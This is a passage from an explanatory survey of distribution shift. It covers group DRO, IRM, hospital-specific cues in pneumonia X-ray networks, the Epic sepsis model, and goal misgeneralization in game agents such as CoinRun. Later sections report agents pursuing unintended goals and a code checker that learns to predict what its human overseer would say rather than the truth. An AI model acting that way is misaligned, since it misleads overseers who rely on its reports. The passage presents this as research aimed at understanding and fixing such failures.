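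The image-only stage also used a contrastive loss, which compares altered copies of the same picture, so this experiment could not rule out contrastive training as the cause. Fang and colleagues therefore tested several contrastive methods on networks trained with ImageNet pictures, and found little or no effective robustness. Changing the phrases used for classification did not explain CLIP's advantage either. The amount of data was an unlikely cause, because earlier studies had found that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness is "dominated by the choice of the training distribution".

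The evidence for this is good, though it comes from much weaker models than OpenAI's. A CLIP-style model trained from scratch on just the recovered titles, descriptions and tags classified only 31.5% of ImageNet images correctly, and Fang and colleagues could not retrain a model on OpenAI's private dataset. Language might still have an effect that appears only at large scale. The caption loss also mattered indirectly, because it let OpenAI train on hundreds of millions of varied images that nobody had sorted into categories.

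### Training for the worst group

The best evidence that the objective can matter comes from group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) tested it on the Waterbirds task in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They pasted photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, usually putting waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, and trained networks to tell the two kinds of bird apart. The background is a spurious feature. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

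Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. Group DRO divides the examples into groups, here the four combinations of bird and background, and minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over all rules f: max over groups g of (1/n_g) · Σ ℓ(f(x), y)

The sum runs over the n_g examples in group g, and ℓ is the same per-example loss as before. A rule that gets all 56 waterbirds on land wrong and everything else right has an average error of 1.2%, but its worst-group error is 100%.

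| Training on Waterbirds | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, standard settings | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Group DRO, standard settings | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Ordinary, strong penalty on large parameters | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty, extra weight on small groups | 93.7% | 90.5% |

With standard settings, both kinds of training fitted every training image, including all 56 of the rare ones. The loss was then close to zero in every group, which left group DRO's objective little to improve. On a second task, recognising hair colour in photographs of celebrities, both methods with standard settings scored 41.1% on the worst group. As in the carmaker's case, a network can satisfy either objective without learning the right rule.

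A strong penalty on large parameters stops the network from fitting every training image, and the objective determines which images it gets wrong. With ordinary training, the network did poorly on the rare group, correctly classifying only 36% of the training images in its worst group. With group DRO, it correctly classified 97.5% of the training images in its worst group, and most of that accuracy carried over to new images.

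Sagawa and colleagues also tried ordinary training with equal numbers of examples drawn from each group, a form of importance weighting, which helps separate the effect of the group labels from that of the objective. With settings tuned for each method, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% for ordinary training, 88.0% with equal sampling and 91.4% with group DRO, so most of the improvement came from knowing the groups. But on a language task, judging whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, equal sampling scored 64.8%, slightly below ordinary training's 66.4%, while group DRO reached 77.7%. Equal sampling and group DRO used the same data and group labels, so the gap between them came from how they combined the losses.

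Either method requires someone to suspect in advance that the background matters and to record it for every training image. The training data must also contain some examples of the rare combination. Without the 56 waterbirds on land, group DRO would have only three groups to compare and, like the carmaker's hundredfold penalty, would have no effect on the missing case.

### Looking for what stays the same

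Group DRO protects against any mixture of the groups in the training data. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is meant to protect against shifts beyond those mixtures as well. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) explain it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* with a classifier that learns to recognise cows by green pasture and camels by sand, and then fails on a cow at the beach. Suppose that 80% of cows stand on pasture in photographs from one country and 90% in photographs from another. The link between cows and grass differs between the two countries, but cows have the same shape in both.

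IRM therefore needs training data divided into environments, such as countries or hospitals. It splits the predictor into a part Φ that extracts features from the image and a part w that turns those features into an answer. With R_e as the average loss in environment e, the goal is to

minimise Σ R_e(w∘Φ), subject to w being the best possible choice for the features Φ in every environment e.

Arjovsky and colleagues ran their test on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits coloured red or green. The task is to tell low digits (0–4) from high ones (5–9), but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a digit's shape predicts its label 75% of the time. Colour predicts the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. In the test environment, colour matches the label only 10% of the time.

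In any mixture of the two training environments, colour is right between 80% and 90% of the time and shape only 75%, so even training for the worse of the two environments would favour colour. IRM can reject colour because the best use of it differs between the environments. A red digit should get a probability of 80% in one and 90% in the other, and no single w gives both. For shape, the right probability is 75% in both. In the experiment, ordinary training scored 87.4% in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment, while IRM scored 70.8% and 66.9%. An ordinary network trained only on greyscale images scored higher on the test, at 73.0%.

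Here the wrong rule has a lower average training loss than the right one, whereas in the braking example both rules had the same loss. IRM rejects the wrong rule anyway by also using information about which environment each image came from. If colour had predicted the label correctly 85% of the time in both environments, it would have met IRM's requirement as easily as shape.

Enforcing the requirement exactly takes too much computation, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty that measures how much rescaling the predictor's output would reduce the loss in each environment. They proved guarantees only for linear features, and the general result needs a number of environments that grows with the number of parameters. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) constructs a predictor that incurs almost no penalty and behaves correctly on nearly all training inputs, yet reverts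 to the ordinary solution on inputs far from them. In another experiment with coloured digits, *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) found IRM no better than ordinary training, while removing the colour, which requires knowing that it is irrelevant, worked perfectly. Later variants relax the need for labelled environments, but *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes how one of them, ZIN, relies on auxiliary information about the examples instead.

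Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of IRM's inventors, then ran the largest comparison of such methods at the time. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) introduced DomainBed, a testbed with nine training methods and seven image datasets. Each dataset has several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They held out each domain in turn for testing and trained on the rest, which took 45,900 networks. When they chose each method's settings using only data from the training domains, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy, IRM 66.0%, group DRO 65.5%, and the best of the nine methods 67.2%.

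On Colored MNIST, one of the seven datasets, IRM no longer had an advantage. It averaged 51.8% over the three possible test domains, against 52.0% for ordinary training. When the researchers chose settings using labelled data from the test domain, IRM rose to 70.2% and ordinary training to 58.5%. So to beat ordinary training on this dataset, IRM needed some information about the deployment distribution as well as the division into environments.

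Ordinary training in DomainBed also used prior knowledge. For most datasets, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured the training images, or turned them grey. They describe this as removing features, because a network that sees the same object in many colours learns to ignore colour. They argue that each method assumes something stays the same between training and deployment, and that nobody can test that assumption in advance.

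### How far broad data goes

Broad data has a large practical advantage over these objectives. An engineer using group DRO must know which feature misleads the model, and one using IRM must find environments in which that feature's influence varies. A large enough collection of images from the web will probably include cows on beaches even if nobody looked for them. Fang and colleagues traced CLIP's robustness to the variety of its training data, and DomainBed found no special objective that clearly beat ordinary training. Since higher accuracy on familiar images usually brings higher accuracy on shifted ones too, it would be reasonable to collect the most varied data available and train in the ordinary way.

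Olawale Salaudeen, a researcher at MIT, thinks this confidence goes too far. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, he says the field tends to assume that ordinary training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment, and that some critical uses need more protection against spurious correlations. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, which he co-wrote, argues that many popular benchmarks do not contain the shifts they are supposed to test. If backgrounds are no more misleading in the test domain than in training, relying on them does not hurt a classifier's accuracy, and ordinary training looks robust. This weakens DomainBed as evidence against special objectives, but it does not show that those objectives work. Colored MNIST does contain a harmful shift, and none of the nine methods exceeded 52% on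 it when the researchers chose settings using the training domains.

Average accuracy can also hide a failure. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched shifted test sets for groups of images on which the usual relation between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the shifted data does not hold. They found such groups in widely used benchmarks, and the images in each group shared recognisable content. In one comparison of chest X-rays, according to MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another, although their average performance there was high. A search for exceptions will tend to find some, so the size of these groups and their shared content matter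 more than their existence.

Web-scale training also makes the old tests harder to interpret. Researchers designed the shifted ImageNet sets for models trained only on photographs, so sketches and paintings were new to them. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) points out that web collections cover so many styles that they may already include the test domains. A web-trained model that recognises a sketched cow may have learned from thousands of sketches. Its success fits the finding that data determines robustness, but it is not evidence that the model can handle a style absent from its data.

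Smaller experiments can have the same problem, because most start from a network that someone else has trained. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) notes that the standard definition of domain generalization requires an unseen test domain but does not explicitly address pretrained networks. A researcher needs a record of everything a model has trained on to know whether a test domain is new to it, and OpenAI kept CLIP's 400 million training images private.

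## Medical predictors on new cameras and in new hospitals

Training the same network twice can produce two predictors that behave differently on new inputs. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed this with ten networks trained to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. All ten had the same architecture, loss and training photographs, and differed only in the random starting values used for fine-tuning, the last stage of training.

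On the ordinary test set of 3,712 photographs, the ten networks scored nearly the same. The researchers then ran a "stress test" on 287 photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data, and the scores varied much more from one network to the next. The extra noise of a smaller test set is unlikely to explain the difference in spread (p = 0.007). Classifiers of skin conditions showed a similar pattern, with identically trained networks diverging when the researchers scored them separately by patients' skin type.

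The carmaker's formula, distance = a·v² + b·f·v², shows how this can happen. The number b matters only on ice, so training on dry roads leaves it at its starting value. If each training run starts b at a random value, every run still fits the dry-road drives perfectly. But at 20 m/s on ice, a run that starts at b = 0.2 predicts 109 metres, while one that starts at b = −0.05 predicts 9 metres.

The ten eye-disease networks had the same loss and data, so the differences in their performance on the new camera came from their random starting values. The experiment proves that a loss and a dataset can leave behaviour on new inputs undetermined, even in a real medical system, though it does not prove that every loss would do so to the same degree. An engineer could not have identified the better networks from the ordinary test, but could have done so with labelled photographs from the new camera.

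D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural failure, in which the training data reward a rule that is wrong in deployment. Choosing among training runs then helps little, since all the runs with good scores have probably learned the bad rule.

### A network that could recognise the hospital

Chest X-rays provide an example of structural failure. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, then tested them on X-rays from a group of hospitals in Indiana.

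They measured performance by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a predictor gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A network trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those sources, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The 0.931 was misleading even for the original hospitals, because the network scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone, about the same as networks trained on just one of the two.

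The combined test was easier because pneumonia was far more common in one place. Mount Sinai's records listed it for 34.2% of X-rays and NIH's for 1.2%. About 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the X-rays without pneumonia came from NIH. Suppose a rule ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai X-ray one score and every NIH X-ray a lower one. Given a random X-ray with pneumonia and a random one without, it ranks them correctly when the first is from Mount Sinai and the second is from NIH, which happens 73% of the time (0.91 × 0.80). In another 25% of pairs, both X-rays come from the same place and tie, which counts as half. The rule's AUC is about 0.73 + 0.13 = 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule on their test set.

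Recognising the hospital also lowers the training loss, which was cross-entropy. A network that predicts the overall pneumonia rate of 10% for every X-ray has an average loss of 0.33. If it instead predicts 34% for Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% for NIH's, its loss falls by about a third, to 0.22, without any medical knowledge. The loss function is not at fault, because a Mount Sinai X-ray really was about 28 times as likely to be labelled "pneumonia", so using the hospital gives better probabilities on the training distribution. In Indiana, the link between the features that identify the hospital and the disease no longer holds.

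A separate network trained to identify where X-rays came from was correct for more than 99.9% of those from Mount Sinai and NIH. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right, but it was not essential. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough on their own to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

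This shows that the information was available, but not that the pneumonia networks used it. To test that, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source. Pneumonia affected 5% of patients in every set, and only its division between the two sources changed:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new patients from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
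| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the networks scored on images from the hospitals they were trained on, but their scores on images from Indiana did not improve. When the training hospitals had equal rates of the disease, the two scores were nearly the same. This is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a spurious feature.

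The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of its 3,807 X-rays showed pneumonia. The sources also labelled their X-rays differently. The software for Mount Sinai counted a case as positive even when the radiologist only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, so some of the fall in Indiana may come from a change in what the label meant. Pooling the Mount Sinai and NIH data did no visible harm in Indiana. The network trained on all the data from both scored higher there (0.815) than those trained on Mount Sinai (0.756) or NIH (0.725) alone, although the margins of error overlap. Its main defect was that its score on the home test greatly overstated its performance elsewhere.

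The problem can arise even if a network is used only in the hospital where it was trained. At Mount Sinai, the inpatient wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell their images apart without error. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). If the emergency department bought the wards' brand of scanner, a network that relied on differences between the scanners' images could start to overestimate emergency patients' risk.

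### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and about one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it. More than half of US hospitals use record-keeping software from Epic Systems, which also sells a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. The first version used a fairly simple statistical formula to give each patient a score from 0 to 100, updated every 20 minutes. Epic built it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*.

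Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, which it developed with data from three health systems. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and other researchers at the University of Michigan, which was not one of the three, published a test of the model on about 38,000 hospital stays and reported an AUC of 0.63. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh says that a patient with an alert had a 12% chance of having sepsis, so staff would need to examine eight patients to find one case. The model raised alerts for nearly one patient in five and still missed 67% of those with sepsis. Epic disputed the study. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the company pointed to 183 patients whom the model would probably have flagged and staff might otherwise have missed. They made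 up 7% of the patients with sepsis.

The first Epic model was built in three health systems and did badly in a fourth. Singh attributes this to how Epic labelled sepsis in the training data, although it looks like distributional shift. Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and set the onset of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis. If a patient had sepsis but no doctor noticed and no bill mentioned it, the training data recorded the patient as healthy, so a low score gave a lower loss. This loss ranks answers wrongly for the patients who most need an alert, so the model does not meet the working definition of outer-aligned.

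The inputs made matters worse, because they included antibiotic orders. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so a model can score well by repeating that suspicion. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered at the University of Michigan. They used 77,582 hospital stays and changed only which of the model's predictions counted:

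| Predictions that count | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Those before any order that suggested treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Only the bottom row matters to a doctor who wants a warning, and there Epic's model did no better than chance. Early predictions are harder for any model, so copying clinicians does not explain the whole decline. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that did not use clinicians' orders, and its AUC also fell between the second and third rows, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUC of Epic's model fell further, by 15 points, which suggests that it relied on clinicians' behaviour, although the two models also differed in other ways.

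### Telling a wrong target from a shift

An evaluator can separate the effects of the target and of shift by changing one at a time. Scoring the model against a different outcome on the same patients shows the effect of the target, while scoring it against the same outcome on different patients shows the effect of shift. The most useful single test scores the model on new patients from the hospitals that supplied the training data, against the outcome that doctors care about. If the model does badly on this test, shift cannot explain the problem. If it still predicts its own training label well, the label is probably at fault. Passing this test but failing in another hospital suggests that shift is the cause.

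Zech and colleagues' network passed on new patients from its training hospitals and did worse in Indiana. For Epic's first model, the published AUCs fill three of the four combinations:

| | Billing or diagnosis codes | Clinical definition, before onset |
|---|---|---|
| Epic's three health systems | 0.76–0.83 | unknown |
| Other hospitals | 0.83 | 0.62–0.63 |

The 0.83 in the lower row comes from a 2023 study by Cull and others, which Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) cite in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Cull's study identified sepsis by diagnosis codes, and the model did as well as Epic had reported. So a model can move to a new hospital without scoring lower if the target stays close to the original. The hospitals in the table also differ in other ways, so this comparison is rougher than a controlled experiment. Outsiders cannot fill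 the empty cell because Epic's three health systems are anonymous.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests of the first model. Much of this range comes from researchers asking different questions rather than from differences between hospitals. The 0.47 is for predictions made before treatment at Michigan, and the 0.83 matches the study that used diagnosis codes.

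The model's performance also varies between hospitals. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, used the same definition of sepsis at four US health systems and still found that the first model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. An earlier comparison of nine hospitals, described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, found that the model caught only 14.7% of cases in two county emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

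Some of this variation may not be harmful shift. Ranking patients by risk is harder when nearly everyone on a ward is very ill, even for a model trained on that ward. A sudden change in patients gives more reason to suspect harmful shift. In April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan switched off the model's alerts because nurses reported getting too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* names dataset shift as a possible cause, but notes that even accurate alerts can overwhelm staff in such a crisis.

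The wrong target best explains why Epic's figures were so much higher than Michigan's and why the alerts were of so little use. Differences between hospitals also made the model's performance hard to predict from one hospital to another. Without the missing measurement, nobody can say exactly how much each problem contributed. The distinction still matters in practice, because adding data from more hospitals with the same billing codes might have reduced the variation but would have trained the model to imitate more clinicians.

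### Retraining at each hospital

Epic changed the target and the training data in the second version of its sepsis model, released in 2022. The new target is Sepsis-3, an international definition based on organ dysfunction around the time of a suspected infection. A company spokesperson says in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, published by Becker's Hospital Review, that this definition did not exist when Epic developed the first model. Hospitals can retrain the new version on their own records.

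Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at the four health systems, all of which had retrained it. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, and it beat the first version at every site. When they counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of recognising sepsis, its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. This is a large improvement on the measure where the first version had failed, as we would expect from a better target. But the new version also uses a more flexible type of model. No site ran it without retraining, so the study cannot show how much the local data contributed.

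At Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts, Dutta and colleagues found no loss of accuracy compared with Epic's own tests. The retrained model had an AUC of 0.89 on Sepsis-3, while Epic had reported 0.84 to 0.88. It was trained on patients from early 2023, and its weekly scores showed no decline between March and August 2024. That is encouraging, but less than six months of observation gives little evidence of how the model would perform after rarer changes such as a pandemic.

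In the same study, changing only the definition of sepsis changed the AUC by as much as 0.09. The model's AUC on the same 198,494 visits was 0.94 under the definition that Medicare uses to judge hospitals, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance. The timing of the warning also mattered. Counting only predictions made before clinicians ordered blood cultures or antibiotics did not lower the Sepsis-3 AUC, but counting only those made before the first lactic acid test, another common sign that clinicians suspect sepsis, lowered it to 0.75.

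Local testing remains necessary after retraining. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Wong and colleagues had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases than it expected or overwhelm its staff with alerts. Even with thresholds set locally, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026) also found that several of Epic's prediction tools were less accurate in outside tests than the company had reported, and that their accuracy varied widely. It recommends local validation. Most of that evidence concerns models that were not retrained locally. Many hospitals still use such models, and as of August 2025 more than 100 organisations were running the first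 sepsis model.

The new target keeps part of the old fault, because it still labels patients with untreated sepsis as not having it. To apply Sepsis-3 to electronic records, Wong and colleagues counted an infection as suspected only if the records showed orders for both cultures and antibiotics. Retraining on local records cannot correct these labels, because each hospital's records leave out the cases its own doctors missed. Finding those cases would require physicians to review the charts of patients nobody had treated for sepsis.

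## A game agent that learned the wrong goal from a correct reward

The pneumonia networks relied on a spurious feature, the hospital. In reinforcement learning, a similar error can misdirect an agent for hundreds of steps, because its actions affect what it encounters next. The best-known demonstration uses a simple video game.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game, CoinRun, to test how well agents handle levels they have not played before. A character starts at the far left of each level and has to get past obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. The only reward is a fixed amount for collecting the coin. The level ends when the character dies or collects the coin, or after 1,000 steps. A program generates the levels, so the supply for training is almost unlimited.

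This reward meets the working definition of outer-aligned because a run that collects the coin scores higher than one that does not, wherever the coin is. But in every ordinary level the coin is at the right-hand end, so the goals "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" lead to the same moves and the same reward.

### Moving the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 ordinary levels for 200 million steps. They used PPO, a standard algorithm that adjusts a network in small steps towards actions that turned out better than expected. Then they moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

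An agent that ignores the coin often picks it up by accident, because the coin may lie in its path. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a script that moved and jumped to the right without any input from the screen got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive.

Langosco and colleagues kept the reward function the same and varied the share of training levels in which the coin was placed at random. When that share was 2%, agents went for the coin much more often than when it was zero, and a larger share helped further.

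The other environments also have a correct reward and a change between training and test. The last row comes from *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), and the other rows come from Langosco and colleagues.

| Environment | Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | Reward for reaching cheese, always in the upper right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the upper right corner |
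| Maze with coloured objects | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and Chests | Reward for opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |
| Monster Gridworld | Reward for apples, penalty for monster attacks, 25 steps | 200 steps, with the monsters often gone early | Went on collecting shields at the expense of apples |

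The yellow gem is the weakest case. A reward for reaching yellow lines doesn't determine whether a red line or a yellow gem is the better substitute, so choosing the gem is wrong only relative to an intention that the designers never put into the reward. The reward in Keys and Chests doesn't have this ambiguity. The agent needed only half of the keys, but it sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory.

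In the cheese maze, Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged that region. Agents did better as the region grew, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why rare examples may fail to correct an agent. Suppose the best possible reward in each level is 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training levels. An agent that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Real training stops somewhat short of the best possible average, and if it stops 0.02 short, this agent's average reward is high enough for training to stop there. The paper proves only that training can produce such an agent,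 and whether it does depends on inductive bias.

Their remedy is to train against the worst case, using a quantity called regret:

regret in a level = best achievable expected reward − the agent's expected reward

The corner-runner has an average regret of 0.01 but a regret of up to 1 in a level where it misses the cheese. A second program searches for levels with high regret and adds them to training, so it keeps moving the cheese until the agent follows it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if an agent's worst-case regret is within a small margin of the minimum, its reward on any mixture of the levels is within that margin of the best achievable. In their experiments on grid mazes, agents trained with existing methods of this type misgeneralized less than agents trained the ordinary way, though they did not always learn the right goal.

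Like group DRO, this method helps by changing the objective, but it doesn't require anyone to label the groups in advance. The new objective changes which levels the agent trains on. This works only if the level generator can move the cheese and the reward is still correct when the cheese moves.

### Competent and incompetent failures

In goal misgeneralization, a system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than the rewarded goal. A system can instead lose its skills, as in an example from Langosco and colleagues' slides, where a CoinRun agent fails because the contrast of the picture has changed.

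Shah and colleagues compared the two failures in one agent. It earned a reward for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order and a penalty for each wrong visit. In training, a partner often showed it the correct order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it through the obstacles and collected repeated penalties, even though its inputs included the rewards it had just received. Following the bad partner earned a large negative total, while doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1.

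The competent agent did more harm because it could still reach the spheres that carried penalties. Langosco and colleagues argue more generally that a capable agent with a wrong goal can bring about arbitrarily bad states, while an incapable one only causes accidents. Whether the capable agent is more dangerous depends on the task, since an incompetent driver can kill people, while a CoinRun agent that ends up at the wrong end of a level only misses a coin. The argument becomes stronger as systems gain skills, because they can then reach a wider range of bad outcomes.

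An agent's own success can also cause the shift. In another of Shah and colleagues' environments, an agent earns rewards by chopping down trees, which grow back more slowly when few are left. While the agent was unskilled, chopping faster always earned more reward. Once it became skilled, it cleared nearly all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to chop less. In a version where trees could not grow back from zero, the agent permanently wiped them out.

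Most of these environments were built to produce the failure, so they do not show how common it is, as Shah and colleagues say of their own examples. The agent that followed its partner is better evidence of how common the failure is, because another team had trained it for a different purpose.

### Correct examples and correct labels

A language model can make the same mistake without any reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating sums such as x + y − 3. In each, the computer asked for the values of two unknowns and then gave the answer. Gopher handled new sums with one or three unknowns correctly, but it often asked a needless question, such as "What's 6?", when given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns. Its instructions were to give the value once all the variables were known, but all ten examples also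 fitted the rule "ask at least one question first".

A second language-model example is doubtful. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Its training may have contained so few harmful requests that the goal "be informative" matched the ratings. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first during training, so they may have preferred answers like this one. In that case the feedback was wrong, as it was for Epic's first sepsis model.

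*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) discusses a code checker trained on a human engineer's labels of code as correct or faulty. Every label is right because the training set includes only code that the engineer can judge without error. Two policies then have a perfect score. One predicts whether the code is correct, and the other predicts what the engineer would say. They give different answers only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice, which is where a checker would be most useful.

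Their formal definition covers this case and the games. Let U be the training objective. A system misgeneralizes its goal on new distributions if:

- it acts optimally for U on every training distribution, and
- on the new distributions it acts optimally for some other objective V, but does very badly by U.

If U and V have the same optimal policies throughout training but different ones elsewhere, a method that may return any system optimal in training may return one that pursues V. Like Zhao's proof with two worlds, this result does not establish how likely that is.

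The conclusion is stronger if the engineer makes mistakes in training that follow a pattern the system can learn. Friedl and colleagues prove that every system optimal for such feedback predicts the engineer's verdict rather than the truth, a failure that comes from the loss.

The checker with perfect labels is a less clear case. It is outer-aligned if its loss measures agreement with the truth, but not if its loss measures agreement with the engineer, because that loss would reward wrong answers on the subtle faults. The two losses are equal on every training example, so nobody can tell from the training record which one the developers used.

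### Why the agent does not notice

A system that detected the change could stop and ask for help, and this approach has some mathematical guarantees. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tried it in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024). They trained one agent on ordinary levels and a second, the expert, on levels where the coin had been moved. When the first agent asked for help, the expert chose the next action.

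Their first methods triggered a request whenever the agent's action probabilities showed uncertainty. This raised the average reward, but the agent made most of its requests at the far right wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely asked when it met a coin in the middle of a level. The researchers then used an anomaly detector called Deep SVDD, which learns what training inputs look like and flags those that differ. It did better than the first methods, but no better than asking at random moments.

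*AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, by Plaut, one of the researchers on the first study, describes a follow-up in which the expert, once asked for help, keeps control for the rest of the level. Neither Deep SVDD nor an ensemble method beat a baseline that picked levels at random and asked for help at the start of them. One of the two best methods was to ask with a small fixed probability at every step. If that probability is 1%, for instance, the agent has asked by step 20 in 18% of levels and by step 100 in 63%. An agent that has missed the coin keeps playing, so most requests come in levels that have gone wrong. The other best method used the probability of the agent's most likely action as a measure of uncertainty. It may have done better than in the first study because an expert who stays in control can go back for the coin.

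The time-based rule works only because waiting at the wall is harmless in CoinRun. Plaut points this out and suggests a version of the game in which reaching the wrong goal kills the agent. A rule that reacts to a lack of progress would usually act too late in that version.

This shift is hard to detect because the coin takes up only a few pixels, while backgrounds, ground colours and monsters vary widely between training levels. Only the arrangement of the familiar elements is new. The agent also need not be uncertain, because going right is a clear choice at every step until it reaches the wall.

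The network may also have discarded information about the coin. Trinh and colleagues trained two helper networks directly on levels with moved coins, to learn when requesting help was worthwhile. The one that received the game's images requested help 11.4% of the time when a coin was visible and never when it was not. The one that received only the agent's internal features requested help more often without a coin (13.4%) than with one (6.1%), and mostly near ledges. They suggest that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. If so, a detector that uses only those features cannot detect the coin. The evidence is indirect, however, and Langosco and colleagues' maps of which pixels affect the agent's reward estimates occasionally highlight the coin.

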